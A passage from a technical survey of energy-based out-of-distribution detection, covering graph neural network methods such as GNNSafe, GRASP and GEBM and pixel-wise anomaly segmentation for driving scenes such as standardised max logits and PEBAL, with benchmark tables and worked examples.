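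Cai and colleagues placed OOD nodes at random in synthetic graphs of 1,200 nodes, with about 12 neighbours per node, and varied the share of neighbours from the same class. In the main comparison, half of the test graph's nodes were OOD. When the OOD nodes belonged to new classes, propagation lowered AUROC from 59.9% to 57.5% on graphs where links were independent of class, and from 60.8% to 58.6% on graphs where two-thirds of links joined nodes of the same class. With two steps at $\alpha=0.5$ and independent errors, the two-group model predicts similar falls, to 58.7% and 59.5%. Class homophily did not help because it gave no information about which nodes were OOD.

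Experiments on real graphs show the same pattern. *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann, 2024) compares plain energy with GNNSafe on the same networks, with the OOD nodes and their links removed from the training graph. Each cell gives the AUROC without and then with propagation.

| OOD nodes | CoraML | Amazon-Photo | Coauthor-CS |
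|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out classes | 89.9% → 91.6% | 75.2% → 75.6% | 89.9% → 92.1% |
| Nodes with few same-class neighbours | 71.2% → 73.1% | 60.0% → 60.5% | 60.5% → 62.4% |
| Random nodes given random binary features | 58.6% → 53.4% | 52.1% → 50.9% | 71.6% → 63.0% |
| Random nodes given normally distributed noise | 25.7% → 35.3% | 42.6% → 46.4% | 28.8% → 36.9% |

Neighbour averaging helps with held-out classes, which tend to form clusters in these graphs. It hurts on all three datasets when the OOD nodes are scattered at random and have binary features. In the last row, plain energy ranks the OOD nodes backwards. Averaging weakens this reversed signal and raises AUROC towards 50%, so the apparent improvement is also a loss of information.

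Averaged across the seven tests, plain energy ranked at least as well as GNNSafe on each of eight datasets. Propagation is therefore a poor default if nothing is known about where the OOD nodes will be.

The model does not explain every failure. At $\alpha=0.5$ the gap factor cannot be negative, so averaging should not reverse a good ranking. Yet *Text Meets Topology* reported a fall to 37.13% on its version of Arxiv. Such a reversal could happen if OOD nodes mostly link to in-distribution nodes with unusually low energies.

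### Adding links between familiar nodes

One response to mixed neighbourhoods is to change the graph before averaging. *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2024) analyses when propagation works and proposes a method called GRASP. The analysis assumes that two nodes of the same kind are linked with probability $\eta_{\text{intra}}$, and two nodes of different kinds with probability $\eta_{\text{inter}}$. Propagation probably helps if $\eta_{\text{intra}}$ is much larger than $\eta_{\text{inter}}$, and probably has no effect or hurts if the two are similar or $\eta_{\text{inter}}$ is larger.

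Their formal theorem requires

$$\eta_{\text{intra}}-\eta_{\text{inter}}>\frac{1}{N_s}$$

where $N_s$ is the number of test nodes of each kind. Under this condition, the difference in mean score between the two kinds is unlikely to shrink by more than a small amount. However, the theorem concerns the sum of the neighbours' scores, which grows with the number of neighbours, and it ignores the spread of scores within each kind.

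In a graph with 1,000 nodes of each kind, and link probabilities of 0.006 within a kind and 0.004 between kinds, the theorem's condition holds because the difference of 0.002 is greater than 0.001. A typical node has ten neighbours, six of its own kind and four of the other. Summing the neighbours' scores doubles the gap between the two kinds, but if the errors are independent it also multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$. The ratio of gap to noise then falls by 37%, so the ranking gets worse even though the condition is met. If a score uses only neighbours, ranking improves when $(2h-1)\sqrt d>1$, where $d$ is the number of neighbours and $h$ is the fraction of them that share the node's kind. With ten neighbours, $h$ must be above about 0.66.

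GRASP's remedy is to add links between training nodes, which are certain to be in-distribution. It picks a set $G$ of them, links every pair in $G$, and then propagates twice or more. Here a higher score means a more familiar node, and scores cannot be negative. On the first step, each node in $G$ collects the scores of the whole set. On the second, it passes them on to its neighbours. With weight $\delta$ on the added links and summed scores, a test node $i$ gains

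$$\delta\times(\text{number of links from }i\text{ to }G)\times\sum_{j\in G}g_j$$

where $g_j$ is the initial score of node $j$. A test node with four links to $G$ gains four times as much as a node with one. The method therefore helps if in-distribution test nodes have more links to $G$ than OOD ones do, which is the condition in the second theorem.

Nobody knows in advance which test nodes are OOD, so Ma and colleagues use MSP as a stand-in. They treat the test nodes with the highest MSP as in-distribution and those with the lowest as OOD, and leave out the uncertain middle. Each training node then gets the score

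$$\frac{\text{links to high-MSP nodes}}{\text{links to low-MSP nodes}+1}$$

A training node with six links to the first group and one to the second scores 3, while one with three links to each scores 0.75. The highest-scoring nodes make up $G$. The program doesn't need to store the added links individually, so the computing resources it needs grow only in proportion to the number of original links and nodes.

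GRASP avoids adding links to test nodes based on guessed labels, since such links could reinforce wrong guesses. But guesses still determine $G$, so GRASP can favour OOD nodes if MSP ranks the test nodes badly. Ma and colleagues report that GRASP outperforms strong baselines in various settings and also works with scores other than energy.

*Graph OOD Detection via Plug-and-Play Energy-based Evaluation and Propagation* (2025) keeps the links but, as Cai and colleagues describe it, reduces how much energy passes between nodes with dissimilar energies. This helps an OOD node surrounded by familiar ones keep its distinct score, but it also makes averaging less able to correct the score of a familiar node wrongly flagged as OOD, because the energies alone do not distinguish the two cases.

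*Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection Goes Neighborhood Shaping* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats differences between neighbouring nodes as the signal instead of averaging them out. Its detector, TopoOOD, measures how much the logits vary between linked nodes around a given node. This could expose an OOD node among in-distribution ones. A tight cluster of OOD nodes with similar logits would be harder to find.

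### Limiting extreme energies

NODESAFE adds two training penalties that make the length and sum of the logits more uniform. In the two-group model, this lowers the noise $\sigma$ before averaging but leaves $h$ unchanged, so it should help less when in-distribution and OOD nodes are mixed together.

Yang and colleagues' results fit this expectation. Averaged over the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, NODESAFE lowered GNNSafe's FPR95 by 28.4 points for altered structure and 18 points for altered features. The reduction was only about 7 points for held-out classes, where in-distribution and OOD nodes are in the same graph, and 2.7 points on Arxiv, where old and new papers also share a graph. In Cai and colleagues' synthetic benchmark, which places nodes from new classes at random, NODESAFE accepted slightly more OOD nodes than GNNSafe in all three types of graph.

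How training controls the logits also matters. LogitNorm, an older method, rescales each logit vector to the same length inside the training loss. Adding it to GNNSafe lowered AUROC on Twitch from 66.82% to 57.50%, whereas NODESAFE raised it. Yang and colleagues explain that the lengths of the network's actual logits still vary widely, because LogitNorm rescales them only for the loss. They also found that their penalties work better once the network classifies well, because logits are chaotic early in training and penalising them then also harms classification.

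### Training an energy function directly

None of these changes makes the classifier's energy a measure of how common a node is in the training data. EnergyDef and DeGEM instead train an energy function for that purpose. Maximum-likelihood training of an energy function $E_\theta$ follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta\big]$$

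A descent step lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples drawn from the model. Once the samples have the same distribution as the data, the two changes cancel on average. The samples only show where the model currently assigns too much probability. They are not examples of what to reject, as the outliers in outlier exposure are.

Sampling is difficult on a graph because an artificial node needs links as well as features. According to Cai and colleagues, EnergyDef generates artificial nodes with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a sample towards lower energy while adding random noise. It also estimates the new nodes' links. EnergyDef needs no class labels, but its reported experiments used OOD validation data to choose between models, an advantage over detectors built from in-distribution data alone.

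In DeGEM, an encoder turns each node and its surroundings, up to several links away, into a vector. A separate network then learns an energy for these vectors, so the sampler only has to generate artificial vectors, not links. DeGEM is designed to work on heterophilic graphs too, where linked nodes usually belong to different classes. It does not average energies afterwards, which would make neighbours' scores more similar, so the encoder can learn to use unlike neighbours as information.

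Cai and colleagues included DeGEM in their synthetic benchmark. The table shows the share of OOD nodes from new classes that each detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution nodes, averaged over ten graphs (lower is better).

| Same-class links | MSP | Energy | GNNSafe | NODESAFE | DeGEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 89.7% | 91.5% | 91.6% | 92.5% | 87.6% |
| One in three | 90.4% | 92.5% | 92.7% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
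| Two in three | 89.0% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 91.6% | 89.3% |

DeGEM has the best result on the heterophilic graphs (first row), but its standard deviation there is 7.7 points, several times its lead over MSP. It still accepts almost nine in ten OOD nodes. On graphs where links don't depend on class, it does worse than the four simpler detectors.

Cai and colleagues also tried a much simpler density model. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the raw features of each known class and scored nodes by their density, ignoring the links. This gave an AUROC of about 80% on all three types of graph, while none of the eight detectors they tested exceeded 63.6%. The comparison favours the Gaussian model because the benchmark generates its features from nearly the same kind of distribution. Still, it shows that the features contained the information needed to detect novel nodes and that the trained networks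 failed to use it.

When the researchers changed how features vary or rewired the links, without adding new classes, all eight detectors were near chance, with AUROCs between 48.9% and 51.5%. Rewiring alone left the features unchanged, so the Gaussian score could not have detected it and was also near chance.

### Combining energies at several scales

A single amount of averaging cannot suit both an isolated odd node and an unfamiliar cluster. Fuchsgruber and colleagues' method, GEBM, therefore calculates three energies for each node and combines them. It first runs the trained GNN with all links removed, so that each node's logits depend only on its own features. It then uses the links in a smoothing step, which replaces each node's values with a weighted average over its surroundings. This avoids counting the graph twice, once in the network's layers and again in the averaging.

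If $f_{j,c}$ is the logit of node $j$ for class $c$, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight of node $j$ in the average for node $i$, the three energies are

$$E_i^{\text{ind}}=-\log\sum_c e^{f_{i,c}}$$

$$E_i^{\text{local}}=-\log\sum_c \exp\Big(\sum_j P_{ij}f_{j,c}\Big)$$

$$E_i^{\text{group}}=\sum_j P_{ij}E_j^{\text{ind}}$$

The independent energy ignores the graph. The local energy averages the logits first and so reflects disagreement about the class, while the group energy averages finished energies, as GNNSafe does. GEBM combines them with a soft maximum, which stays close to the highest of the three:

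$$E_i^{\text{GEBM}}=\log\big(e^{E_i^{\text{ind}}}+e^{E_i^{\text{local}}}+e^{E_i^{\text{group}}}\big)$$

Suppose half the weight in a node's average goes to nodes with logits (8, 0) and half to nodes with logits (0, 8). Each node alone has an energy of about −8, so the group energy is also about −8 and nothing looks unusual. The averaged logits are (4, 4), which gives a local energy of about −4.7. The combined energy is about −4.6, so the final score reflects the conflict between neighbours.

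The group energy probably adds less to the combined score than you would expect from the formula. The log-sum-exp function is convex, so if the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the local energy is never below the group energy. The group energy is then never strictly the highest of the three, and including it raises the combined score by at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

GEBM also corrects energies far from the training data. Many networks behave like linear functions there, so logits can grow without limit as features become more extreme, and the energy falls when it should rise. Fuchsgruber and colleagues fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's logits on its own training nodes and replace every logit by

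$$\hat f_{i,c}=f_{i,c}+\gamma\log N(f_{i,c}\mid\mu_c,\sigma_c^2)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. With a mean of 8, a standard deviation of 2 and $\gamma=1$, a logit of 8 becomes about 6.4, while an extreme logit of 40 becomes about −90. The extreme logit now makes the node look unfamiliar, because the Gaussian penalty grows with the square of the distance.

The corrected energy does not always define a density with a finite total, although they claim to prove that it does. In a linear classifier, a class's logit stays the same when the input moves at right angles to that class's weight vector, so with two or more features the total over all inputs is infinite. The practical benefit does not depend on a finite total, since the energy still rises in almost every direction away from the data.

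The improvement is largest for the noisy features where the other energy scores failed. With normally distributed noise, GEBM's AUROC was 86.4% on CoraML, 92.4% on Amazon-Photo and 90.0% on Coauthor-CS. With random binary features, it was 94.5%, 64.2% and 99.5%. Gains on held-out classes were smaller. GEBM matched GNNSafe on CoraML (91.6%) and was ahead by less than a point on Coauthor-CS, but on Amazon-Photo it reached 83.6% against GNNSafe's 75.6%. Averaged over all seven types of shift, GEBM ranked first on all eight datasets, and its AUROC was 5.8 to 10.9 points higher than plain energy's.

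In an ablation, a single component had a higher AUROC than the combination on each of three shifts: 99.7% against 89.8% on normally distributed noise, 79.8% against 73.1% on nodes with few same-class neighbours, and 91.7% against 89.7% on held-out classes. The component was different each time, whereas the combination worked reasonably on all three shifts, so it is a good choice if nobody knows which shift to expect. Without the Gaussian correction, the combination's AUROC on normally distributed noise fell to 1.4%, which means its ranking was almost perfectly reversed.

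GEBM was less sensitive to one of the seven shifts, in which the least central nodes in the graph were OOD. Its advantage also depends on the network. With a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, GEBM's AUROC on held-out classes was 85.0%, below the 90.2% of plain energy. Fuchsgruber and colleagues limit the method to graphs with class homophily, where linked nodes tend to share a class. On a heterophilic graph, the logits of ordinary neighbours would favour different classes, and averaging them would make familiar nodes look novel.

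### Nodes with several labels

A protein can have several functions, so a graph of interacting proteins needs a multi-label classifier. *ML-GOOD* uses a GCN to compute a logit $f_{i,j}$ for each node $i$ and label $j$, and then the usual label-wise energies $E_{i,j}$. Instead of adding them up as JointEnergy does, it combines their mean with their highest value:

$$E_i^{\text{ML}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}E_{i,j}+\max_j E_{i,j}$$

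Here a higher score means a more novel node. The method uses the graph only through the GCN and does not average energies between neighbours.

The stated reason for the second term is that a plain mean could hide labels with high energy. The label with the highest energy has the lowest logit and usually clearly does not apply. The dog walker's logits of (2, 1.5, −4, −4) in the earlier four-label example give a mean energy of −0.97 and a highest energy of −0.02. Most nodes have at least one clearly absent label, so the extra term is usually near zero. The mean ranks nodes exactly as JointEnergy does, because it is the same sum divided by $-K$. The new formula therefore differs noticeably from JointEnergy only for nodes where every label is at least plausible.

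*ML-GOOD* also trains with auxiliary OOD nodes and energy margins, and tests in-distribution margins of −65, −75 and −85 on PPI, a dataset of protein interactions. If half of a node's labels apply and the others are clearly absent, a margin of −65 pushes the logits of the present labels to an average of about 130. Correct predictions can reach such values without increasing the classification loss, but a wrong prediction of that size increases it greatly.

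The table compares the AUROC of *ML-GOOD* with that of GNNSafe++, the only other graph method tested, and that of the best other method on each dataset. DBLP is an academic network, and the other four datasets contain biological data. In the last three rows, the OOD nodes come from mixing the features of existing nodes.

| Dataset | GNNSafe++ | Best rival | *ML-GOOD* | FPR95 of *ML-GOOD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
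| OGB-Proteins | 50.36% | 50.60% | 50.71% | 94.97% |
| PPI | 43.77% | 50.38% | 54.50% | 91.81% |
| DBLP | 81.03% | 83.06% | 81.84% | 93.65% |
| PCG | 90.05% | 90.05% | 95.31% | 20.94% |
| HumLoc | 75.10% | 75.10% | 82.07% | 94.40% |

On OGB-Proteins and PPI, *ML-GOOD* has the highest AUROC but hardly beats random guessing. The OGB-Proteins result comes from a random 20% sample of the dataset, because the full graph needed too much memory. On DBLP, the Mahalanobis score does better than *ML-GOOD*, with a higher AUROC and an FPR95 of 64.46%.

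The abstract claims AUROC gains of 5.26% within a domain and 6.54% across domains. The first figure is exactly *ML-GOOD*'s lead over the best rival on PCG alone. The average gain across the five datasets in the table is about 3.0 points over the best rival and 4.8 points over GNNSafe++. In a test across datasets, with HumLoc as in-distribution and the related EukLoc as OOD, *ML-GOOD* reached 72.65% and the best rival, MSP, reached 66.20%, a difference of 6.45 points.

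Removing the label-specific energies lowered AUROC from 95.31% to 66.31% on PCG and from 82.07% to 63.98% on HumLoc, but by less than one percentage point on DBLP and OGB-Proteins. This supports giving each label its own energy, at least on some datasets. The ablation does not show whether the added maximum helps, and the six baselines do not include JointEnergy, the most obvious comparison.

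## Energy for each pixel of a segmented image

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. A network for driving scenes labels each pixel as road, car, person, sky or another class from a fixed list. Most networks in this literature learn 19 classes from Cityscapes, a set of labelled street scenes from European cities. None of these classes covers a dog or a lost crate, but the network still has to give the object's pixels one of the 19 labels. In *Standardized Max Logits*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car that doesn't stop for a dog because its network labels the dog as road.

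Anomaly segmentation is the task of marking the pixels of such unknown objects, so each pixel needs its own score.

### From logits to an energy map

A pixel has exactly one class, so its logits belong to one softmax and the single-label formula carries over directly. If $f_{c,\omega}$ is the logit for class $c$ at pixel $\omega$, the pixel's energy is

$$E_\omega(x)=-\log\sum_{c=1}^{K}e^{f_{c,\omega}(x)}$$

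These values form an energy map with the same height and width as the image. For 19 classes and a 2048×1024-pixel image, the formula reduces about 40 million logits to 2.1 million energies.

Segmentation networks do most of their computation at a lower resolution than the image. The encoder that Jung and colleagues use produces one feature vector for every 8×8 block of pixels. Later layers turn these features into logits, and interpolation enlarges these to full size. Calculating energy from the full-size logits, as the formula implies, adds a line of high energy wherever two familiar classes meet. For example, the interpolated logits halfway between a road pixel with logits (10, 0) and a car pixel with logits (0, 10) are (5, 5). Their energy is −5.7, although both original pixels have an energy of −10. Interpolating the two energies instead would give −10.

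Many detectors then smooth the map with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. Like energy propagation in a graph, this assumes that neighbours tend to be of the same kind. Finally, the detector marks every pixel whose energy is above a threshold. With a threshold of −8, it would accept the road and the car in the example but mark the border between them.

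By default, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) chooses the threshold that best balances precision and recall on the test images, then deletes very small marked regions. This is convenient for comparing detectors, but it uses the test labels, whereas a car needs a threshold fixed in advance.

Newer detectors often use Mask2Former, a network that predicts a set of masks with class scores for each mask. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) multiplies the class scores by the masks to get one value per class at each pixel, then applies the log-sum-exp to them. Mask2Former isn't trained with a softmax over these combined values, so the Boltzmann derivation supports the score even less here.

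### The test sets

*Lost and Found* (2016) introduced LostAndFound, a set of 112 stereo video sequences with 37 types of small obstacle on the road. Its test set has 1,203 images, and the labels cover only the obstacles and the road surface. LostAndFound counts children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes includes both, so Chan and colleagues removed the images containing them to make LostAndFound-NoKnown.

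Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, relabelled some of the LostAndFound images so that buildings, trees and other familiar surroundings also count in the evaluation. The resulting dataset, Fishyscapes Lost & Found, has 100 public validation images and 275 hidden test images. For Fishyscapes Static, they pasted animals, sofas and other objects into Cityscapes validation images. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, left Static out of their comparison because many detectors train on similar pasted objects and so may learn to recognise the pasting.

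Road Anomaly, from *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019), contains 60 web photographs of animals, rocks, lost tyres and similar hazards. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) excludes it from the main experiments because 60 images are too few to show that a method generalises. Chan and colleagues extended it into RoadAnomaly21, which has 100 images and 26 types of object. Their other set, RoadObstacle21, has 327 images of obstacles on roads, some taken at night or in snow. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) adds ComsAmy, a benchmark with more varied weather and more complicated scenes than existing tests.

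Anomalous pixels are much rarer in some of these sets than in others. The shares below are calculated from pixel counts that Blum, Chan and their colleagues report, and they exclude pixels that the tests ignore.

| Test set | Region scored | Anomalous share of scored pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | Road | 0.8% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Whole scene | 0.3% |
| Fishyscapes Static | Whole scene | 2.4% |
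| RoadAnomaly21 | Whole scene | 14% |
| RoadObstacle21 | Road | 0.3% |

Random scores have an AP roughly equal to the share of anomalous pixels, so an AP of 15% would be far above chance on Fishyscapes Lost & Found but close to chance on RoadAnomaly21.

### Results without retraining

In *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured plain energy as a baseline for PEBAL, their method of training with outliers. The network was a DeepLabv3+ with a WideResNet-38 backbone, already trained for ordinary segmentation. Each cell gives AUROC, AP and FPR95 in per cent, with anomalous pixels as the positives.

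| Test set | MSP | Max logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 85.49 / 38.20 / 18.56 | 94.52 / 65.45 / 15.56 | 94.45 / 66.37 / 15.69 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 89.29 / 4.59 / 40.59 | 93.41 / 14.59 / 42.21 | 93.72 / 16.05 / 41.78 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 92.36 / 19.09 / 23.99 | 95.66 / 38.64 / 18.26 | 95.90 / 41.68 / 17.78 |
| Road Anomaly | 67.53 / 15.72 / 71.38 | 72.78 / 18.98 / 70.48 | 73.35 / 19.54 / 70.17 |

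Energy has a higher AP than the max logit on all four sets, but only by 0.6 to 3 points. Apart from their sign, the two scores differ by at most $\log 19$, or about 2.9, and by almost nothing where one class clearly dominates. Both have considerably better AUROC and AP than MSP. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, however, MSP has a slightly better FPR95 than either.

LostAndFound and Fishyscapes Lost & Found use images from the same recordings, and energy's AUROC is almost the same on both, but its AP is 66% on LostAndFound and 16% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Most of this difference probably comes from which pixels are scored. The LostAndFound evaluation includes only the road and the obstacles, so false alarms on trees, buildings and distant traffic don't count.

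Energy has a slightly higher AP on Road Anomaly than on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, although its AUROC is 20 points lower. If anomalous pixels are about as common in Road Anomaly as in its extended version, RoadAnomaly21, random scores would have an AP of about 14%, so energy's 19.54% is a poor result.

The choice of trained network can matter more than the choice between energy and the max logit. With another WideResNet-38 checkpoint, energy's AP on Fishyscapes Static was 19.22%, less than half the earlier figure, while on Fishyscapes Lost & Found it hardly changed (14.29%). The network in the table was trained on a non-standard split of Cityscapes, which probably put the standard validation cities in its training data. Static pastes objects onto images from those cities, so the network had probably already seen the backgrounds, which would make the pasted objects stand out more.

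Shoeb and colleagues tested the max logit with a newer encoder, DINOv2. It reached an AP of 60.19% on LostAndFound-NoKnown and 42.73% on RoadObstacle21, where MSP with an older network had reached only 15.72%. Softmax entropy, which also measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, reached the same 42.73% on RoadObstacle21 with DINOv2, so much of the gain on that dataset probably comes from the encoder.

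Pixel metrics also give large objects more influence. In RoadAnomaly21, anomalies fill between 0.5% and 40% of an image, so finding one of the largest can outweigh missing dozens of small ones. Chan and colleagues therefore also count connected regions. MSP missed 204 of the 262 anomalous regions in RoadAnomaly21, even when an overlap of just over 25% counted as a detection, and produced 681 false regions.

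### How a high AUROC can hide many false alarms

Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels, of which 1,000 (1%) belong to an unknown object. Suppose also that 5% of the familiar pixels have higher energy than every pixel of the object, perhaps because they lie on the edges of buildings, and the other 95% have lower energy. AUROC is then 95%, because an anomalous pixel has higher energy than a familiar one in 95% of random pairs.

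But 5% of the 99,000 familiar pixels is 4,950 pixels, nearly five times the size of the object. A threshold low enough to mark the whole object also marks all of these, so only 1,000 of the 5,950 marked pixels, or 17%, are correct. Precision is even lower at stricter thresholds because the false alarms have the highest energies, so the AP is only about 9%. If half the pixels were anomalous and the ranking were equally good, AUROC would still be 95%, but AP would be about 85%.

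On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a plain energy threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels also flags 42% of the familiar ones. Anomalies make up only 0.3% of all scored pixels, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged pixels belongs to an unknown object.

*DriveOSS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 3D driving scenes, where the detector scores points instead of pixels. Across five combinations of network and sensor, energy's AUROC ranged from 46.53% to 72.27% and its AP from 0.26% to 7.96%. The two metrics can also rank detectors in opposite orders. LIDO, a rival method, had a higher AUROC than any of the energy detectors, at 92.97%, but its AP of 3.35% was less than half that of the best one. That energy detector found some anomalies with relatively few false alarms, but had to flag 94.67% of the familiar points to find nearly all the anomalies.

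### Causes of error

Object boundaries are a source of false alarms because the network is less certain there and interpolation mixes the logits of the two classes. An 8-pixel-wide boundary across a 2048-pixel-wide image contains about 16,400 pixels. The average anomalous region in Fishyscapes Lost & Found has about 2,700, so a single long edge can produce more false positives than there are anomalous pixels to detect.

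Jung and colleagues found that the typical range of the max logit also differs between predicted classes. An unknown object that the network labels as road can have a higher max logit than a real train labelled as train. Any single threshold that catches the object then also flags the train as unknown. Rare classes are probably wrongly flagged more often, because the network has seen few examples of them and may give even correct predictions low logits.

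Distant obstacles may cover only a few dozen pixels. Chan and colleagues set their minimum region size for RoadObstacle21 at 50 pixels, based on the smallest obstacles in the labels. One 8×8 block of an encoder like that of Jung and colleagues covers 64 pixels, so the features for such an obstacle are bound to include some of the surrounding road, and the obstacle's energy can then be close to the road's.

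The most serious error is a confident wrong label. Blum and colleagues show a segmentation network confidently labeling a tiger as a person. Energy is low whenever some class has a high logit, whether or not that class is correct. If the tiger's pixels have the same logits as a real person's, no formula that uses only each pixel's logits can distinguish them. High energy also doesn't prove that an object is unknown, since a familiar object can have high energy when it is blurred or partly hidden.

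The network's internal features can recover some of the missing information. Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, measure how much of a pixel's feature vector lies along the main directions of familiar features, and combine this with energy. On miniMUAD, a small driving dataset, AUROC was 81.71% for energy, 82.80% for the feature score and 85.39% for the combination. An ensemble of networks did better at the highest recall. They do not report AP, so it is unclear how many false alarms the combination would remove in practice.

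### Standardised max logits

Jung and colleagues correct for class levels without retraining the network. They run it on the training images and, for each predicted class $c$, calculate the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the max logit. For a new pixel with max logit $L_\omega$ and predicted class $\hat y_\omega$, the standardised max logit (SML) is

$$S_\omega=\frac{L_\omega-\mu_{\hat y_\omega}}{\sigma_{\hat y_\omega}}$$

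A higher value means a more familiar pixel. The score is similar to *TriScore*'s centred energy, but it depends on the predicted class and also corrects for spread.

Suppose max logits have a mean of 14 for road pixels and 8 for train pixels, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. The model labels a pixel of an unknown crate as road, with a max logit of 10, and an ordinary train pixel has a max logit of 8. The raw score ranks the crate pixel as more familiar than the train pixel. Standardising by the mean and standard deviation of each pixel's predicted class gives −2 for the crate and 0 for the train, which correctly ranks the crate as less familiar.

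The full method then marks all pixels near a change of predicted class as a boundary zone and replaces their scores with averages of neighbouring scores from outside the zone. It repeats this four times with a narrower zone each time, so scores from the interior of each region gradually spread towards the edge. A final Gaussian filter smooths the whole map, using a 7×7 grid of pixels spaced six apart.

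The table shows the effect of each step on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, with a ResNet-101 backbone.

| Score | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 92.00% | 18.77% | 38.13% |
| Standardised | 96.54% | 27.61% | 15.46% |
| Standardised, boundaries corrected | 96.82% | 31.63% | 14.58% |
| Standardised, boundaries corrected, smoothed | 96.89% | 36.55% | 14.53% |

Standardisation accounts for almost all of the improvement in FPR95, but only half of the improvement in AP. The boundary and smoothing steps depend on it. When Jung and colleagues applied them to raw max logits, AP fell by 1.45 points and FPR95 rose by 2.60, probably because averaging across a border mixes values from classes whose typical max logits differ.

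These gains also matter for ordinary segmentation, because every familiar pixel that the detector flags loses its correct label. Jung and colleagues measured the mean overlap between predicted and true regions on Cityscapes, using the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels. The overlap fell from 80.33% to 26.19% with the max logit, but only to 68.65% with the full SML method, which increased processing time from 61 to 75 milliseconds per image.

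Jung and colleagues warn that smoothing could erase very small obstacles. With their settings, if an obstacle is at most six pixels wide and high, each pixel's own score gets only about 16% of the weight in its smoothed score. The other 84% goes to pixels outside the obstacle.

### Why the ranking changes between datasets

Tian and colleagues compared energy with SML on three trained networks. The table gives AP for energy and then for SML. "Second WideResNet-38" is the checkpoint that uses the standard Cityscapes split.

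| Test set | WideResNet-38 | Second WideResNet-38 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 16.05% → 22.74% | 14.29% → 21.71% | 25.79% → 36.55% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 41.68% → 66.72% | 19.22% → 32.04% | 31.66% → 48.67% |
| Road Anomaly | 19.54% → 17.52% | 23.48% → 22.16% | 24.44% → 25.82% |
| LostAndFound | 66.37% → 25.89% | not reported | not reported |

SML is clearly better on both Fishyscapes sets with every network. In these sets, whole street scenes with many familiar classes are scored, and differences in score levels between classes hurt detection most in such scenes. On Road Anomaly, SML makes little difference to AP. Its scenes look less like Cityscapes, so class statistics from the training images may fit them poorly.

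On LostAndFound, SML does far worse than energy, with an FPR95 of 44.48% against 15.69%. Tian and colleagues point out that nearly all the familiar pixels in this test are road, which leaves few class differences to correct. That explains why SML gains nothing, but it doesn't explain why SML does so much worse. Standardisation doesn't change the order of two pixels labelled "road", so it can only change how they compare with pixels that have other labels, most of which are likely to be obstacles in this test.

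With the same means and standard deviations as before, suppose the network labels a crate as a train with a max logit of 8, and a worn patch of road has a max logit of 12. The raw score correctly ranks the crate as less familiar. SML gives the crate 0, because 8 is average for a train, and gives the road −1, which reverses the correct order. When road is the only familiar class, a logit that is low for road is useful evidence of an obstacle, and standardising by predicted class removes that evidence.

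## Training segmentation models to give unknown objects high energy

Training with outliers changes the logits, so it can separate unknown objects from familiar ones that would otherwise get the same logits. PEBAL (pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning), from Tian and colleagues, applies this idea to street scenes by combining the energy margin loss with an extra output that lets the network abstain from choosing a known class. At test time, the score is still the energy over the known classes.

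### Outliers pasted into street scenes

Training needs pixels that are known to be OOD. An earlier method, Meta-OoD, took whole images from MS-COCO. Tian and colleagues object that the labelled pixels in those images are generally all anomalous, which makes training unstable and removes the street surroundings that the network needs for its ordinary task. Their procedure, AnomalyMix, instead cuts objects out of COCO images along the objects' labelled outlines and pastes them into Cityscapes scenes, so that a single training image contains both familiar and anomalous pixels.

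The objects come from 297 COCO images that contain neither Cityscapes classes nor anything from the test sets. Varying each object's position and appearance gives a practically unlimited number of training scenes. But the network could learn to recognise the pasting instead of the object, and results on Fishyscapes Static can't rule this out, because its anomalies are pasted too. The obstacles in LostAndFound stood on real roads, so an improvement there is better evidence that the network recognises unknown objects.

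### Energy margins for pixels

PEBAL calculates each pixel's energy $E_\omega$ from the 19 known classes, excluding the extra output. The margin loss penalises a familiar pixel if its energy is above $m_{\text{in}}=-12$ and a pasted pixel if its energy is below $m_{\text{out}}=-6$, in each case by the squared difference.

Suppose road pixels and the pixels of a pasted laptop all start with an energy of −10. Each road pixel has a penalty of 4 and each laptop pixel a penalty of 16. If the laptop fills 1% of the image and road fills the rest, the road pixels account for 96% of the total penalty, so early training mostly lowers the energy of the road.

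Two small terms act on the energy map as a whole:

$$\ell_{\text{reg}}=\sum_\omega \beta_1\,|E_\omega-E_{N(\omega)}|+\beta_2\,|E_\omega|$$

Here $N(\omega)$ is the set of horizontally and vertically neighbouring pixels, $\beta_1$ is 0.0005 and $\beta_2$ is 0.000003. The $\beta_1$ term favours smooth maps because a pixel next to an anomalous pixel is usually anomalous too.

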